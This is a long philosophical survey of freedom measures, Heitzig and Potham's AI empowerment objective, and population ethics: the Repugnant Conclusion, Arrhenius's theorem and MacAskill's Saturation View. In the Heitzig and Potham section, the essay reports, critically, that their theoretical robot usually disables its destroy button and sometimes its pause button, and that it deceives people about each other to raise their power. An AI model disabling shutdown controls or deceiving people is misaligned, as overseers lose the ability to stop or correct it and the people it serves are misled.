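Bargaining solutions depend only on the parties' payoffs, and most of the other criteria depend only on how much welfare each person has. Two versions of Shared could both have humans at 8 and powerful agents at 10. In the first, people choose their own work, homes, partners and religion. In the second, a benevolent ruler makes these choices and gives each person the life they would have chosen. According to welfarism, the two are equally good, since everyone has the same welfare in both. Someone who values freedom for its own sake will think the first is better.

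A welfarist can reply that having choices is part of what makes a life go well, as Blackorby and colleagues allow when they include liberty in welfare. If so, people under the ruler must have something extra, perhaps better health, to bring them up to 8. The two views still disagree, because the welfarist must say that the better health fully makes up for the lost choices. Readers may also dislike the second version because real rulers seldom know what everyone would choose and may not stay benevolent, but the example rules out both problems.

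### Having options and using them

In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental value, which lies in helping people get something they want. If Ann always orders the same meal from a menu of ten, she can lose the other nine options and still eat as well as before. If freedom also has intrinsic value, she may still lose something. Sen's best-known example compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go hungry, but only the person fasting could have eaten. A briefing paper from the think tank ODI (2001) reports Sen's conclusion that information about welfare is too narrow to reflect the value of freedom, so we should assess freedom directly.

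Sen's capability approach assesses how well people fare by what they are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well nourished. A person's capability is the range of combinations of functionings they could achieve. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving for lack of food have similar functionings but very different capabilities, because only the first could choose to eat.

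Sen left the choice of which capabilities matter most to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead proposed a list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and argued that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. Her thresholds resemble a welfare floor, but plenty of one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another. We can't tell from the welfare figures whether any of the four futures would meet her thresholds.

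G. A. Cohen complained that Sen's formulations make life sound valuable only if people actively choose most of it. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, calls this the charge of having an "athletic" image of the person. Such a view would be strange, since babies benefit from being fed, and everyone from clean air, without choosing either. But Sen also counts a public health programme that clears a district of malaria as a gain in freedom, because it gives the residents what they would have chosen.

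By that standard, the benevolent ruler provides some freedom too, as long as he would respond if people's wishes changed. Pettit defends Sen by arguing that what matters is whether people's preferences are decisive, and that they are not truly decisive if their effect depends on someone else's favour. This seems the best explanation of what is wrong with the second version of Shared, where people get what they would choose only while the ruler wants them to.

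### Counting options

Economists have tried to measure how much freedom a person has. *Freedom* (Ryan 2012) describes the usual approach, which starts with a finite list of options and compares opportunity sets. An opportunity set contains the options open to someone in a particular situation, from which they can pick one. Because this approach takes the options as given, it ignores negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others.

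Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for ranking opportunity sets:

- Equality of no-choice situations: having only one option gives the same freedom whichever option it is.
- Monotonicity: having two different options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Together these imply that the set with more options always gives more freedom, and that sets of equal size give equal freedom. Suppose the options are careers, and that the ranking is transitive:

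1. Having only medicine gives the same freedom as having only poetry. If we add farming to both, medicine and farming give the same freedom as poetry and farming.
2. Having only farming gives the same freedom as having only plumbing. If we add poetry to both, farming and poetry give the same freedom as plumbing and poetry.
3. Medicine and farming therefore give the same freedom as plumbing and poetry. We can repeat this method for larger sets.
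4. Medicine and farming give more freedom than farming alone. If we add poetry to both, three careers give more freedom than two.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive principle". It ignores how similar the options are. Suppose Ann can travel only by train, or only in a blue car. The first axiom implies that she is equally free in both situations. If we add a red car to both, independence implies that a train and a red car give her no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. But in the second case she has to drive, and the colour of the car hardly matters. Sen objected that counting also ignores how good the options are. Three careers that Ann would hate count the same as three she would love.

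One reply is to measure how diverse the options are, for example by treating the two cars as a single option. This deals with the cars but not with the careers, because three hateful careers can be very different from one another. It also requires a judgment about which differences matter, since two churches may look much the same to an atheist but not to their members.

Another reply is to value a set by its best option. Then all of Ann's options except her favourite are worthless, and the benevolent ruler takes nothing of value from anyone. In *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, a survey of these measures, Foster considers combining this rule with counting. He also considers an approach on which an option matters if the person might come to prefer it. Kenneth Arrow suggested giving each possible preference a probability. Suppose Ann is equally likely to become a music lover or a sports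 fan. A music lover gets 10 from a concert and 2 from a football match, and a sports fan gets the reverse.

| Tickets Ann can choose between | Number of options | Expected value of her best option |
|---|---|---|
| One concert seat | 1 | 6 |
| Two seats at the same concert | 2 | 6 |
| One concert seat, one match | 2 | 10 |
| Two concert seats, one match | 3 | 10 |

The second concert seat adds nothing, as it should, but this result depends on which preferences we allow. If we include someone who longs to sit in that particular seat, it counts too, and if we include every conceivable preference, every option counts again. This approach also explains why it is useful to keep options open only while we don't know what Ann will want. Once she has become a music lover, a ruler who hands her a concert ticket has given her everything the measure counts.

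### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have turned the capability approach into one of several proposed criteria for AI systems. Their system, which they call a robot, tries to increase people's power to get whatever they might want, rather than to learn what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham 2025) introduced their measure of this power and reported a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham 2026) revised the measure and derived more of it from axioms.

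A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. For each goal, the robot estimates the person's capability C, which is the probability that they would attain the goal if they had it, discounted for delay. The estimate takes into account that people make mistakes, follow social norms and have to predict what others will do. The person's power is then

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …), with ζ greater than 1

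The sum is an effective number of attainable goals, and the logarithm expresses it in bits. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. Because ζ is greater than 1, unreliable options count for less. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

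The robot combines different people's power by the formula

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)), with ξ greater than 0

When ξ is 1, each person adds one divided by their effective number of goals to a sum, and a smaller sum is better. If Ann and Ben can each attain four goals, the sum is ¼ + ¼ and P is 1 bit. If Ann can attain two and Ben eight, the sum is ½ + ⅛ and P falls to 0.68 bits, although their individual powers add up to 4 bits in both cases.

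This strongly protects people with little power. With ξ at 1, the robot would never reduce Ann from two attainable goals to one in order to benefit one other person who also has two, however large the benefit. But it would if doing so raised two such people from two goals each to five, because the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. A higher ξ protects Ann against larger groups.

Finally, the robot combines P over time and over the ways events might turn out:

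L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

E stands for the expected value, and each P is the combined power at one time step. The positive parameters η and ρ make the robot averse to uneven power over time and to risk. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later power counts for less. In the simulation it was 0.99, so a contribution to the sum counts about 23,000 times less if it comes a thousand steps later. This is hard to reconcile with impartiality between people living at different times.

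### What follows from the axioms

Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms determine the formulas for I and P, apart from the choice of units and the values of ζ and ξ. For individual power, they assume, among other things, that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing and that a person's powers in two unconnected settings add up. For combined power, they assume anonymity and aversion to inequality, so the proof can't persuade anyone who wasn't already averse to inequality. The axioms for time and for uncertainty each leave three possible forms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that give the robot the incentives they want. For pragmatic reasons, they also choose the simplest form for C.

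The support for their claims about the robot's behaviour varies a good deal:

| Behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits the number of options it offers, asks for confirmation, makes binding commitments | Mathematical results for one person in simple situations |
| Disables its destroy button but usually not its pause button | Derivation for one person, with approximations and numerical examples |
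| Unlocks a door for someone and moves out of the way | Simulation with one robot and one simulated human |
| Shares resources equally, follows a driving norm, withholds a means of self-harm, deceives people about each other | Small worked examples |
| Withholds means of harming others, teaches useful skills, moderates conflicts fairly | Conjecture |

The robot offers about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want. If ζ is 2 and β is 3, that is 19 options. The person would pick the right one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent if the robot offered five. The robot does limit the number of options, but a person who knew what they wanted might well prefer to have only five.

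If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and is fairly patient, the robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys. (The calculation in the 2025 paper gave two confirmations.) The robot also benefits people by committing itself in advance, because they can plan better if they know how it will respond.

The result about the buttons is less reassuring, because the robot usually disables the button that would destroy it, expecting people to lose power permanently if they press it. In one numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 units, and the robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot disables a button only when it expects people to have more power as a result, so they are unsure whether this behavior is undesirable. But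 the robot's expectation could be wrong, and people would most want the buttons to work when it is.

In the simulation, a door blocked a person's way to a green square. Heitzig and Potham treated every open cell in the grid as a possible goal and gave the robot no information about the square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This supports the claim that a system can help someone without information about what they want, though only in a very small world where more access is always better.

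One of their worked examples shows the robot deceiving people to increase their power. Two people can each cooperate or defect, with these chances of attaining their goals:

| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3/4 each | First 1/3, second 1 |
| First person defects | First 1, second 1/3 | 1/6 each |

If the robot makes each of them believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and both have a 3/4 chance. With accurate beliefs, one of them would have only a 1/3 chance, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people, which would amount to admitting that the power to attain goals is not the only thing that matters.

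### New people

Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise when a system acts on a very large scale, and leave them open. But if we apply their formula to populations of different sizes, it already implies that creating anyone with finite power makes the outcome worse, because each extra person adds a positive amount to the sum, and a larger sum is worse. For example, if Ann can attain four goals, P is 2 bits. If we add Ben, who can attain 1,024, P falls to 1.99 bits.

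This follows from two of their axioms. They assume that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and that P rises with each person's power. Adding someone less than all-powerful must therefore lower P. Their view is in effect a critical-level view with an infinite critical level, and a world with no people would score infinitely well. The formula gives no reason to kill anyone if we keep the dead on the list as people with very little power, but it does give a reason to prevent births. We could avoid this by comparing each person's contribution with a fixed amount, but we would then have to give up the axiom about all-powerful people and decide how much freedom makes a new life an improvement.

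The four futures have no figures for power, but suppose each individual can attain as many goals as their welfare figure. With ξ at 1, the sums in billions are as follows, and lower is better:

| Future | Everyone counts | Only the original 10 billion humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Concentrated | 3.34 | 3.33 |
| Fallback | 5.17 | 5.00 |
| Vast | 1,002.63 | 2.50 |

Shared comes first either way, because giving the agents more power hardly affects the sum. Vast moves from last to second if the newcomers don't count. The measure is designed for humans, so someone has to decide whether it covers other kinds of mind. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), an economic model of AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy, distinguishes whether a system can make its own strategic decisions from whether it has welfare. An AI system may do the first without having the second,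 so the ability to choose doesn't settle whether its freedom matters.

### Copies

Freedom is hard to measure when beings can copy themselves. Suppose a digital person can attain eight goals, one of which is to make a copy of herself. If we added up everyone's bits of power, an equally capable copy would double the total from 3 to 6, so the best policy would be to fill the world with copies. Heitzig and Potham's formula instead favours forbidding the copy, even though this takes away one of her options, because one person with seven goals gives a sum of 1/7, which is lower than the 1/4 given by two people with eight goals each.

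Copying also affects how people share resources. If a human and a digital person start with equal shares and the digital person then makes nine copies of herself, an equal split per person would cut the human's share from a half to one eleventh. A limit on copying would restrict the digital person's freedom, but without one, her copying would restrict everyone else's.

### Freedom to harm

Under Pattanaik and Xu's rule, Ann gains freedom if she becomes able to poison Ben's well, because she has one more option. Ben's loss appears only when we look at his options as well. Nussbaum's approach avoids this problem because her list contains only capabilities worth protecting, and she has argued that some freedoms, such as the freedom of industries to pollute, are not worth protecting.

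Heitzig and Potham count Ben's death as one of Ann's possible goals, on a par with learning the piano, and rely on the effect on Ben to outweigh it. Their robot estimates Ben's prospects by averaging over everything Ann might want. If she has eight possible goals, including Ben's death, and the robot's model of her behaviour includes no norm against killing, it will treat her as having a one in eight chance of trying to kill him. It may then restrict peaceful people. If the robot instead learns that Ann would never hurt anyone, the measure counts her power to do so as a pure gain and does not capture Pettit's point that Ben's safety now depends on her goodwill.

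The robot can also be very protective against self-harm. In one worked example in the 2025 paper, a person can attain about a hundred goals, and the robot could give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. It does so only if the chance that they would take it at each step is below about one in a million. Many people who value freedom would think an adult is entitled to take larger risks than that.

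### Engineered preferences

Suppose the ruler in the second version of Shared trains people from childhood to want the lives he has planned, instead of finding out what they want. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, this could be an excellent policy. If the training is thorough, measures based on the preferences people might come to have do no better, because nobody will ever want the options he removes.

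Counting attainable goals resists this kind of manipulation. Training a person to want only one thing doesn't increase their power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, since the robot considers every possible goal, whether or not anyone has it. But this also means that the training doesn't reduce their power. A person who could still become a doctor if they wanted to counts as free to become one, even if the training ensures that they never will want to.

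Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could also learn which goals people are likely to have and give those goals more weight. This would make the system more useful but give it a reason to change people's goals. Suppose Ann could attain one goal for certain and another with probability 0.2, and is equally likely to want either. With ζ at 2, the weighted sum is 0.52. If the system persuades her to favour the easy goal, so that its weight rises to 0.9, the sum rises to about 0.90, although she can't do anything she couldn't do before.

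Perrier argues that satisfying a preference someone has induced in you does not contribute to welfare in the same way as satisfying one you formed yourself. A welfarist who accepts this can say that people under the second ruler are worse off than they feel, but would still have to explain which preferences are a person's own, since parents and teachers also shape what children want. One plausible test is whether people could learn how they came to have a preference, consider alternatives and change their minds. The subjects' preferences would fail this test if the ruler had also trained them never to ask where those preferences came from.

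## Whether a larger population can make up for worse lives

Vast ranks first on the total view and last on the average view, because the two views disagree about whether a trillion lives at welfare 1 can make up for lower welfare elsewhere. Many people feel sure that they can't. Parfit's mere addition argument challenges this reaction by moving from excellent lives to a huge number of lives barely worth living, through steps that each seem not to make things worse.

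### The mere addition argument

Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100. In the version that MacAskill uses in the Forethought draft, the argument alternates between two premises:

- Dominance Addition: if everyone who already exists becomes better off, and we also add people whose lives are worth living, the new outcome is at least as good as the old one.
- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: if the same people exist in two outcomes, the one with more total welfare and more equality is better.

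| Population | People, in billions | Welfare of each | Premise used to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | |
| A+ | 10, plus 10 new people | 101, and 50 for the new people | Dominance Addition |
| B | 20 | 80 | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |
| B+ | 20, plus 20 new people | 81, and 40 for the new people | Dominance Addition |
| C | 40 | 64 | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |

Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a fifth. After twenty rounds, about 10 million billion people each have a welfare of 1.15. Parfit imagined the people in this last population, Z, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. If betterness is transitive, Z is better than A. The same argument works from any excellent starting population, so it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

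The total view can produce such results even with small populations. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2025) compares 10 people with decent lives at welfare 10 to 101 people who barely survive in poverty at welfare 1. The totals are 100 and 101, so the total view ranks the poor population as better.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that for any excellent population and any number of people in agony, there is a better population made up of those people in agony and enough others with lives barely worth living. Total welfare in A is 1,000 billion. If 100 billion people have a welfare of −100 and 12,000 billion have a welfare of 1, the total is 2,000 billion, so the total view ranks this outcome above A. A critical-level view with its level at 2 also ranks the outcome above A if the 12,000 billion people have a welfare of 3 instead of 1.

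The average view avoids both conclusions when we compare whole populations. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that it still leads to what they call Repugnant Addition when many other people exist. Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare of 0. Adding 10 people with a welfare of 10 raises the average to 0.10, while adding 200 people with a welfare of 1 raises it to 0.17. So the average view favours adding many poor lives over a few excellent ones if the rest of the world is doing badly enough. Variable-value views have the same problem.

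### Arrhenius's theorem

One might hope that some cleverer formula would avoid all these results. Arrhenius proved that none can, at least if we want a complete ranking based on welfare. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) restates one of his theorems informally as a choice between six unwelcome conclusions. Stated as conditions that we would like a ranking to meet, they are:

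| Condition | Views that give it up |
|---|---|
| Quality: some excellent population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living | Total view |
| Non-sadism: adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives | Average, critical-level and variable-value views |
| Equality: equal welfare for everyone is at least as good as an unequal distribution with the same number of people and a lower total | Geometrism |
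| Limited priority: enough excellent lives can make up for one life being slightly bad instead of barely good | Maximin |
| Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone is better off in one, that one is better | None of these |
| Addition: if adding some people who are worse off than everyone else makes things worse, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad | None of these |

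The theorem shows that no complete and transitive ranking meets all six conditions. Maximin violates limited priority because, under it, a single life at −1 outweighs any number of excellent lives. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't remove the difficulty, because Arrhenius proved further theorems with the Very Repugnant Conclusion in its place. The total view also implies that conclusion.

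Sakamoto proves a related result in a few lines. Suppose we want to avoid the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, and we think that sharing a given total equally never makes things worse and that small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Suppose also that making everyone else much better off can make up for adding one person at welfare 0. We start with ten people at welfare 10.

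1. If the ten people gain enough, perhaps reaching 20 each, we can add someone at 0 and the outcome is at least as good as before.
2. Once one person has 0, adding more people at 0 makes no difference. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one life just above 0 must be at least as good as adding any number just below 0, and adding any number just above 0 must be at least as good as adding one just below. As all these lives approach 0, the additions must become equally good.
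3. We can therefore add another 1,989 people at 0. The 2,000 people have a total of 200, and sharing it equally gives each of them 0.1.
4. If we now raise everyone very slightly, 2,000 people just above 0.1 are better than ten people at 10. By adding more people in step 3, we could make the final level as low as we liked.

The assumption in step 1 seems the easiest to give up. Sakamoto constructs a rule that does without it and avoids both conclusions. The rule adds two numbers: a function of total welfare that never exceeds a ceiling, and the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which counts as 0 if anyone is at or below 0. For populations with a positive total, a simple version is

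value = total ÷ (total + 1) + geometric mean

Ten people at welfare 10 score 10.99. If we add one person at 0, the geometric mean becomes zero and the score falls to 0.99, which is lower than the 1.5 for a world with a single person at welfare 1. It is hard to believe that one neutral life could make a world so much worse, and Sakamoto doesn't claim that the rule is an acceptable solution.

Knutsson (2024) rejects the common view that population ethics is exceptionally difficult. He thinks largely correct answers were published long ago. The theorems are compatible with this opinion, since a contradiction between six conditions doesn't show that all six are equally plausible.

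### Accepting or resisting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer argue that it isn't repugnant. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and a large group of philosophers and economists published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, arguing that a satisfactory theory need not avoid it. Someone can agree with the statement without thinking that Z is better than A. MacAskill and Tarsney both signed it and later developed a view that avoids the conclusion.

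People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion often say that we can't imagine huge numbers, so we picture a crowd when we should picture millions of billions of people. This is a reasonable worry about our reaction to Z, but it also applies to our reaction to the people in agony in the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since we can't imagine 100 billion of them either. Another defence is that lives barely worth living may be better than we suppose. A reader of the Forethought newsletter suggests that on a demanding account of welfare, like Mill's, even such a life would have to be fairly rich. This makes Z more attractive, but it also means many ordinary lives fall below zero.

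Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels instead reject transitivity. They can say that A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, but B is not better than A. If they also say that A is better than B, then none of the three populations is better than both of the others, and someone who always moved to a population at least as good could go from A to A+ to B and back to A. A criterion for ranking futures should not allow this, which seems a strong reason not to reject transitivity.

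A less drastic response is to say that some populations can't be compared. Parfit's original argument claimed only that A+ was no worse than A, because A+ adds people without making anyone else better off. If A and A+ are incomparable, then B can be better than A+ without being better than A. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* explains how critical-range views make this idea precise. On these views, adding a life above a certain range of welfare improves a population, while adding one within the range makes the new population incomparable with the old one.

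Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5, and one population is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in that range. The argument from A then stops after eleven rounds, when everyone has about 8.6 and the next people added would have only 4.3. But the view still ranks 10,000 billion people at 5.1 above A, so a low range gives up much of what we wanted to protect. Adding lives within the range, which is supposed to be neither good nor bad, can also prevent a clear gain for everyone else from counting as an improvement. If ten people each gain 1 and we add ten people at 3, the result is better at a critical level of 0 but worse at 5, so the two populations are incomparable. Thornley raises objections to both critical-level and critical-range views. Allowing incomparability doesn't avoid Sakamoto's theorem either, because the proof never assumes that all populations are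 comparable.

The remaining response is that some goods outrank any amount of lesser goods, as Mill thought some pleasures do. Suppose no number of lives below 10 can outweigh enough lives above 10. After ten rounds everyone has 10.7. The next round raises these people to 10.8, adds as many others at 5.4, and then gives everyone 8.6. The last change increases both equality and total welfare, but it is worse on this view because it removes every life above 10. Yet a life at 10.01 is hardly different from one at 9.99. Parfit hoped to make such a view more plausible by combining it with imprecision, so that there would be no exact point where the lesser lives began. Imprecision hides the boundary, but somewhere along the scale a small loss in quality must still outweigh any gain in numbers.

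### Copies and the value of variety

All these responses rank populations by how many people there are and how well off they are, and ignore whether their lives differ. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same conscious life N times on computers is worth about N times as much as running it once, or about the same. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the emulated people are conscious, cut off from the outside world, and identical down to every random event they experience.

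As Kent notes, copies would probably be cheaper than new people, because scanning a brain is likely to cost more than running another copy of the software. Suppose a scan costs 100 and each run costs 1. A budget of 1,010 would pay for ten different people or 910 copies of Alice. If each copy counts as much as a different person, we should choose the copies of Alice unless her life would be much worse than the others' would be.

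This is a simple case of the monoculture problem, which arises for any view that accepts both the Pareto principle and anonymity. MacAskill thinks that a world of copies loses some value. He compares lives to works of art, saying that Michelangelo's *David* had a special value when it first existed and that each further replica adds less. He also imagines a wonderful new kind of moment that nobody ever experiences, because people forever repeat another moment that is very slightly better.

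A critic discussing the Forethought draft on the Effective Altruism Forum applies this example to torture. If the worst possible torture were slightly worse than another, we would hardly want both to occur for the sake of variety, nor would we prefer the worse one. The critic adds that if a polar bear walks a route no bear has ever taken, the novelty has no value if it doesn't affect anyone's welfare. The torture example shows only that variety in bad things isn't good, which MacAskill can accept. The polar bear example is a better objection because it separates novelty from enjoyment.

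Another commenter on the forum thinks people count variety twice. In real life, sameness causes boredom and loneliness, so we imagine that people in the uniform world are worse off even after stipulating that they aren't. A reader of the Forethought newsletter similarly argues that copies of one person could never meet anyone different from themselves, so either their lives would be much worse or their friendships would be illusions. These points explain much of the reaction to a single repeated person, but less of the reaction to an entire community copied a trillion times, where everyone has real friends.

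In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill values variety for the wrong reason. Following Mill and Wilhelm von Humboldt, the essay holds that people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of living, so no theorist can work out the best future in advance. That is a good reason to protect freedom and experimentation now. But the essay grants that some futures are much better than others, and anyone who says so needs some way of comparing them.

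### The nine-cell model

MacAskill developed the Saturation View with Tarsney. It places all the possible kinds of life or experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good life adds to the welfare at its own place on the map and at nearby places, and the same amount of extra welfare adds less value where there is already a lot. The value of an outcome is the sum, over every place on the map, of

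C × [φ(P) − φ(N)]

P and N are the amounts of positive and negative welfare that reach that place, and φ is a function that rises more and more slowly towards 1. C is the most value the place can contribute. The full theory uses an integral because the map is continuous.

In MacAskill's simplified model, the map is a three-by-three grid, with C equal to 1 in each cell. The centre cell is for lives with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and each of the other eight is for a different kind of life with more welfare or more suffering. A life in an outer cell spreads its welfare equally over that cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, which is four cells in total for a corner and six for the middle of a side. A life in the centre cell affects only that cell. The function is φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1).

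In one of his examples, two lives of a corner kind, with welfare levels of 3 and 5, together give 2 units to each of four cells. A life at 6 of a neighbouring side kind gives 1 unit to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have 3 units each, which makes each cell worth 0.75, and two have 1 unit each, which makes each worth 0.5, so the good lives contribute 4. A life at −4 of another corner kind puts 1 unit of suffering in each of four cells. This subtracts 2, so the outcome is worth 2.

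If we have 600 units of welfare to create, the model strongly favours variety:

| How the 600 units are used | Value | Limit as welfare grows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical lives of a side kind | 5.94 | 6 |
| Lives spread evenly over the eight outer kinds | 8.85 | 9 |

Even a million times as much welfare of a single kind would score less than 6. The Saturation View therefore violates Arrhenius's dominance condition, because a population can be worse than another of the same size even if everyone in it is better off. As MacAskill acknowledges, the view also violates limited priority when the map is almost full, because no further benefit can then add much value.

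MacAskill keeps the premises of the mere addition argument, but only for changes that preserve the kinds of life in the population. Suppose we begin with a varied population that scores 8.85. Making everyone in it better off and adding any number of people at 0.001 is an improvement. The next step in the argument would make everyone equal at a level barely above 0. But lives at that level can belong only to the centre cell, so this step would change the kinds of life in the population, and the restricted premise doesn't apply. The resulting population could score at most 1, so it is worse than the original.

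### Why should poor lives fill so little of the map?

Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion this way depends on the assumption that lives barely worth living can reach only a limited part of the map, however many of them there are. MacAskill calls this low-welfare confinement. The nine-cell model builds it in, but the result depends heavily on where the model sets the welfare boundary. A life at 0.01 belongs to one of the eight outer kinds, so 60,000 people at 0.01 score the same 8.85 as 60 people at 10 if both groups are equally varied. With the boundary at 0.01, the model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for lives below 0.01. The full theory has more ways to avoid it, because better lives can reach further across the map, but someone still has to decide how far.

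MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways. First, he argues that the map represents which differences are worth having, not independent facts, so our judgment that Z is worse than A is evidence about how to draw it. Second, he argues that some valuable experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely pleasant versions, so worse lives have less variety available to them.

A critic of the Forethought draft calls low-welfare confinement an ad hoc patch, and thinks barely good lives might just as well be more varied than excellent ones. The criticism seems right about the first defence. If we draw the map to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding it is no longer evidence for the map. A commenter on LessWrong, where MacAskill also posted about the draft, notes that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every kind of life can have low welfare.

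The second defence also fails for lives with great highs and lows. A person could experience insight, love and agony, and have a total welfare just above 0. Such people could be as varied as we like. MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to separate experiences rather than whole lives, and so accepts that enough of these mixed lives could be better than fewer excellent ones. He doesn't find that version repugnant, and is commissioning research on whether other people do. Anyone who thinks agony makes Z worse will probably disagree with him.

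We can see how much depends on the map by scoring the four imagined futures. Suppose each kind is worth x ÷ (x + 10), where x is its total welfare in billions, and suppose humans are one kind and powerful agents another. Fallback then scores 1.04, Shared 1.39 and Concentrated 1.66. The score for Vast depends on the newcomers:

| Assumption about the newcomers | Value of Vast | Rank |
|---|---|---|
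| A new kind of life, with the same limit as the others | 2.23 | First |
| The same kind of life as the humans | 1.43 | Second |
| A new kind of life, with a limit of 0.1 because their welfare is so low | 1.34 | Third |

### Does anyone benefit from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing identical excellent lives with varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In his replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill answers that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for people. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life over one endlessly repeated moment makes some parts of that life less good, but that we don't think those parts have a complaint.

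The comparison with art is fair, but it makes variety one more value that competes with people's welfare. The comparison with a single life assumes that we may treat everyone's lives like parts of one life, which is the assumption Rawls rejected in the idea of a sympathetic observer. The Forethought newsletter reader who made the point about friendship thinks the separateness of persons is a more serious problem for the Saturation View than for the total view, which at least counts each person's welfare independently of what anyone else has experienced.

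MacAskill's view lacks separability, so the value of a life can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose blissful lives of one corner kind have already put 9,999 units in each of four cells. Creating any number of further such lives adds at most 0.0004, while giving one person a small new pleasure of the opposite corner kind, worth only 0.02, adds about 0.015. The same newsletter reader objects to this sort of result, complaining that a single M&M could matter more than perfect bliss for any number of people if nobody had ever tasted anything like it.

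MacAskill replies that such cases would be extremely rare. He expects the real map to have at least trillions of trillions of regions, and each life to affect very few of them. The ancient Egyptians would then affect the value of a birth today only if their lives were very similar to the new one. He also prefers a function that stays almost straight until a region is nearly full. One example is x ÷ (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 when x is 0.5. A second copy of an excellent life would then be worth nearly as much as the first, so having an identical twin would barely reduce the value of a person's life.

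These choices make the Saturation View behave much like the total view in ordinary circumstances. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum respond that the Repugnant Conclusion also concerns extraordinary circumstances, so the Saturation View should give good answers in such circumstances too. They add that we might never find out whether distant aliens had already filled the regions we care about.

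A reader named Vitalik worried that if a billion people all have similar, moderately good lives, the view might favour spending extra resources on creating one tycoon, because no such life exists yet. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life differs in kind, which takes more than higher welfare. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement. He also notes that, applied to whole lives, the view would favour helping unusual people over ordinary people who were worse off, which is a major reason he applies it to experiences.

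### Outcomes with a great deal of suffering

MacAskill regards very bad outcomes as the most serious problem for his view. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, adding more of it eventually makes almost no difference to an outcome's value. Suppose suffering of one corner kind has put 9,999 units in each of four cells, and nobody has a good life. Adding a billion more people who suffer in the same way lowers the value by less than 0.0004, while adding one person with a welfare of 0.005 raises it by about 0.005. On this view, doing both is therefore an improvement, although each of the billion people suffers as much as they would if no one else existed.

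One alternative is to let suffering add up without limit. Then enough lives that are only slightly bad could make a world of bliss worse than a world of enormous suffering, which reverses the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It would also bring back fanaticism, this time about tiny chances of immense suffering. The Cosmos Institute thinks MacAskill has no third option. He could set a much larger limit on suffering than on happiness, but that only postpones the problem. It also implies that no number of good lives can make up for certain amounts of suffering.

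He argues that other views can't easily do better. Suppose we think there's an even chance that we live in an otherwise empty universe or in one that already contains enormous suffering. Suppose also that one option would create one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. Any view that limits how bad an outcome can be, and ranks gambles by expected value, will sometimes recommend that option. So the Saturation View shares this problem with other views, but the problem is also a reason to doubt such limits in general.

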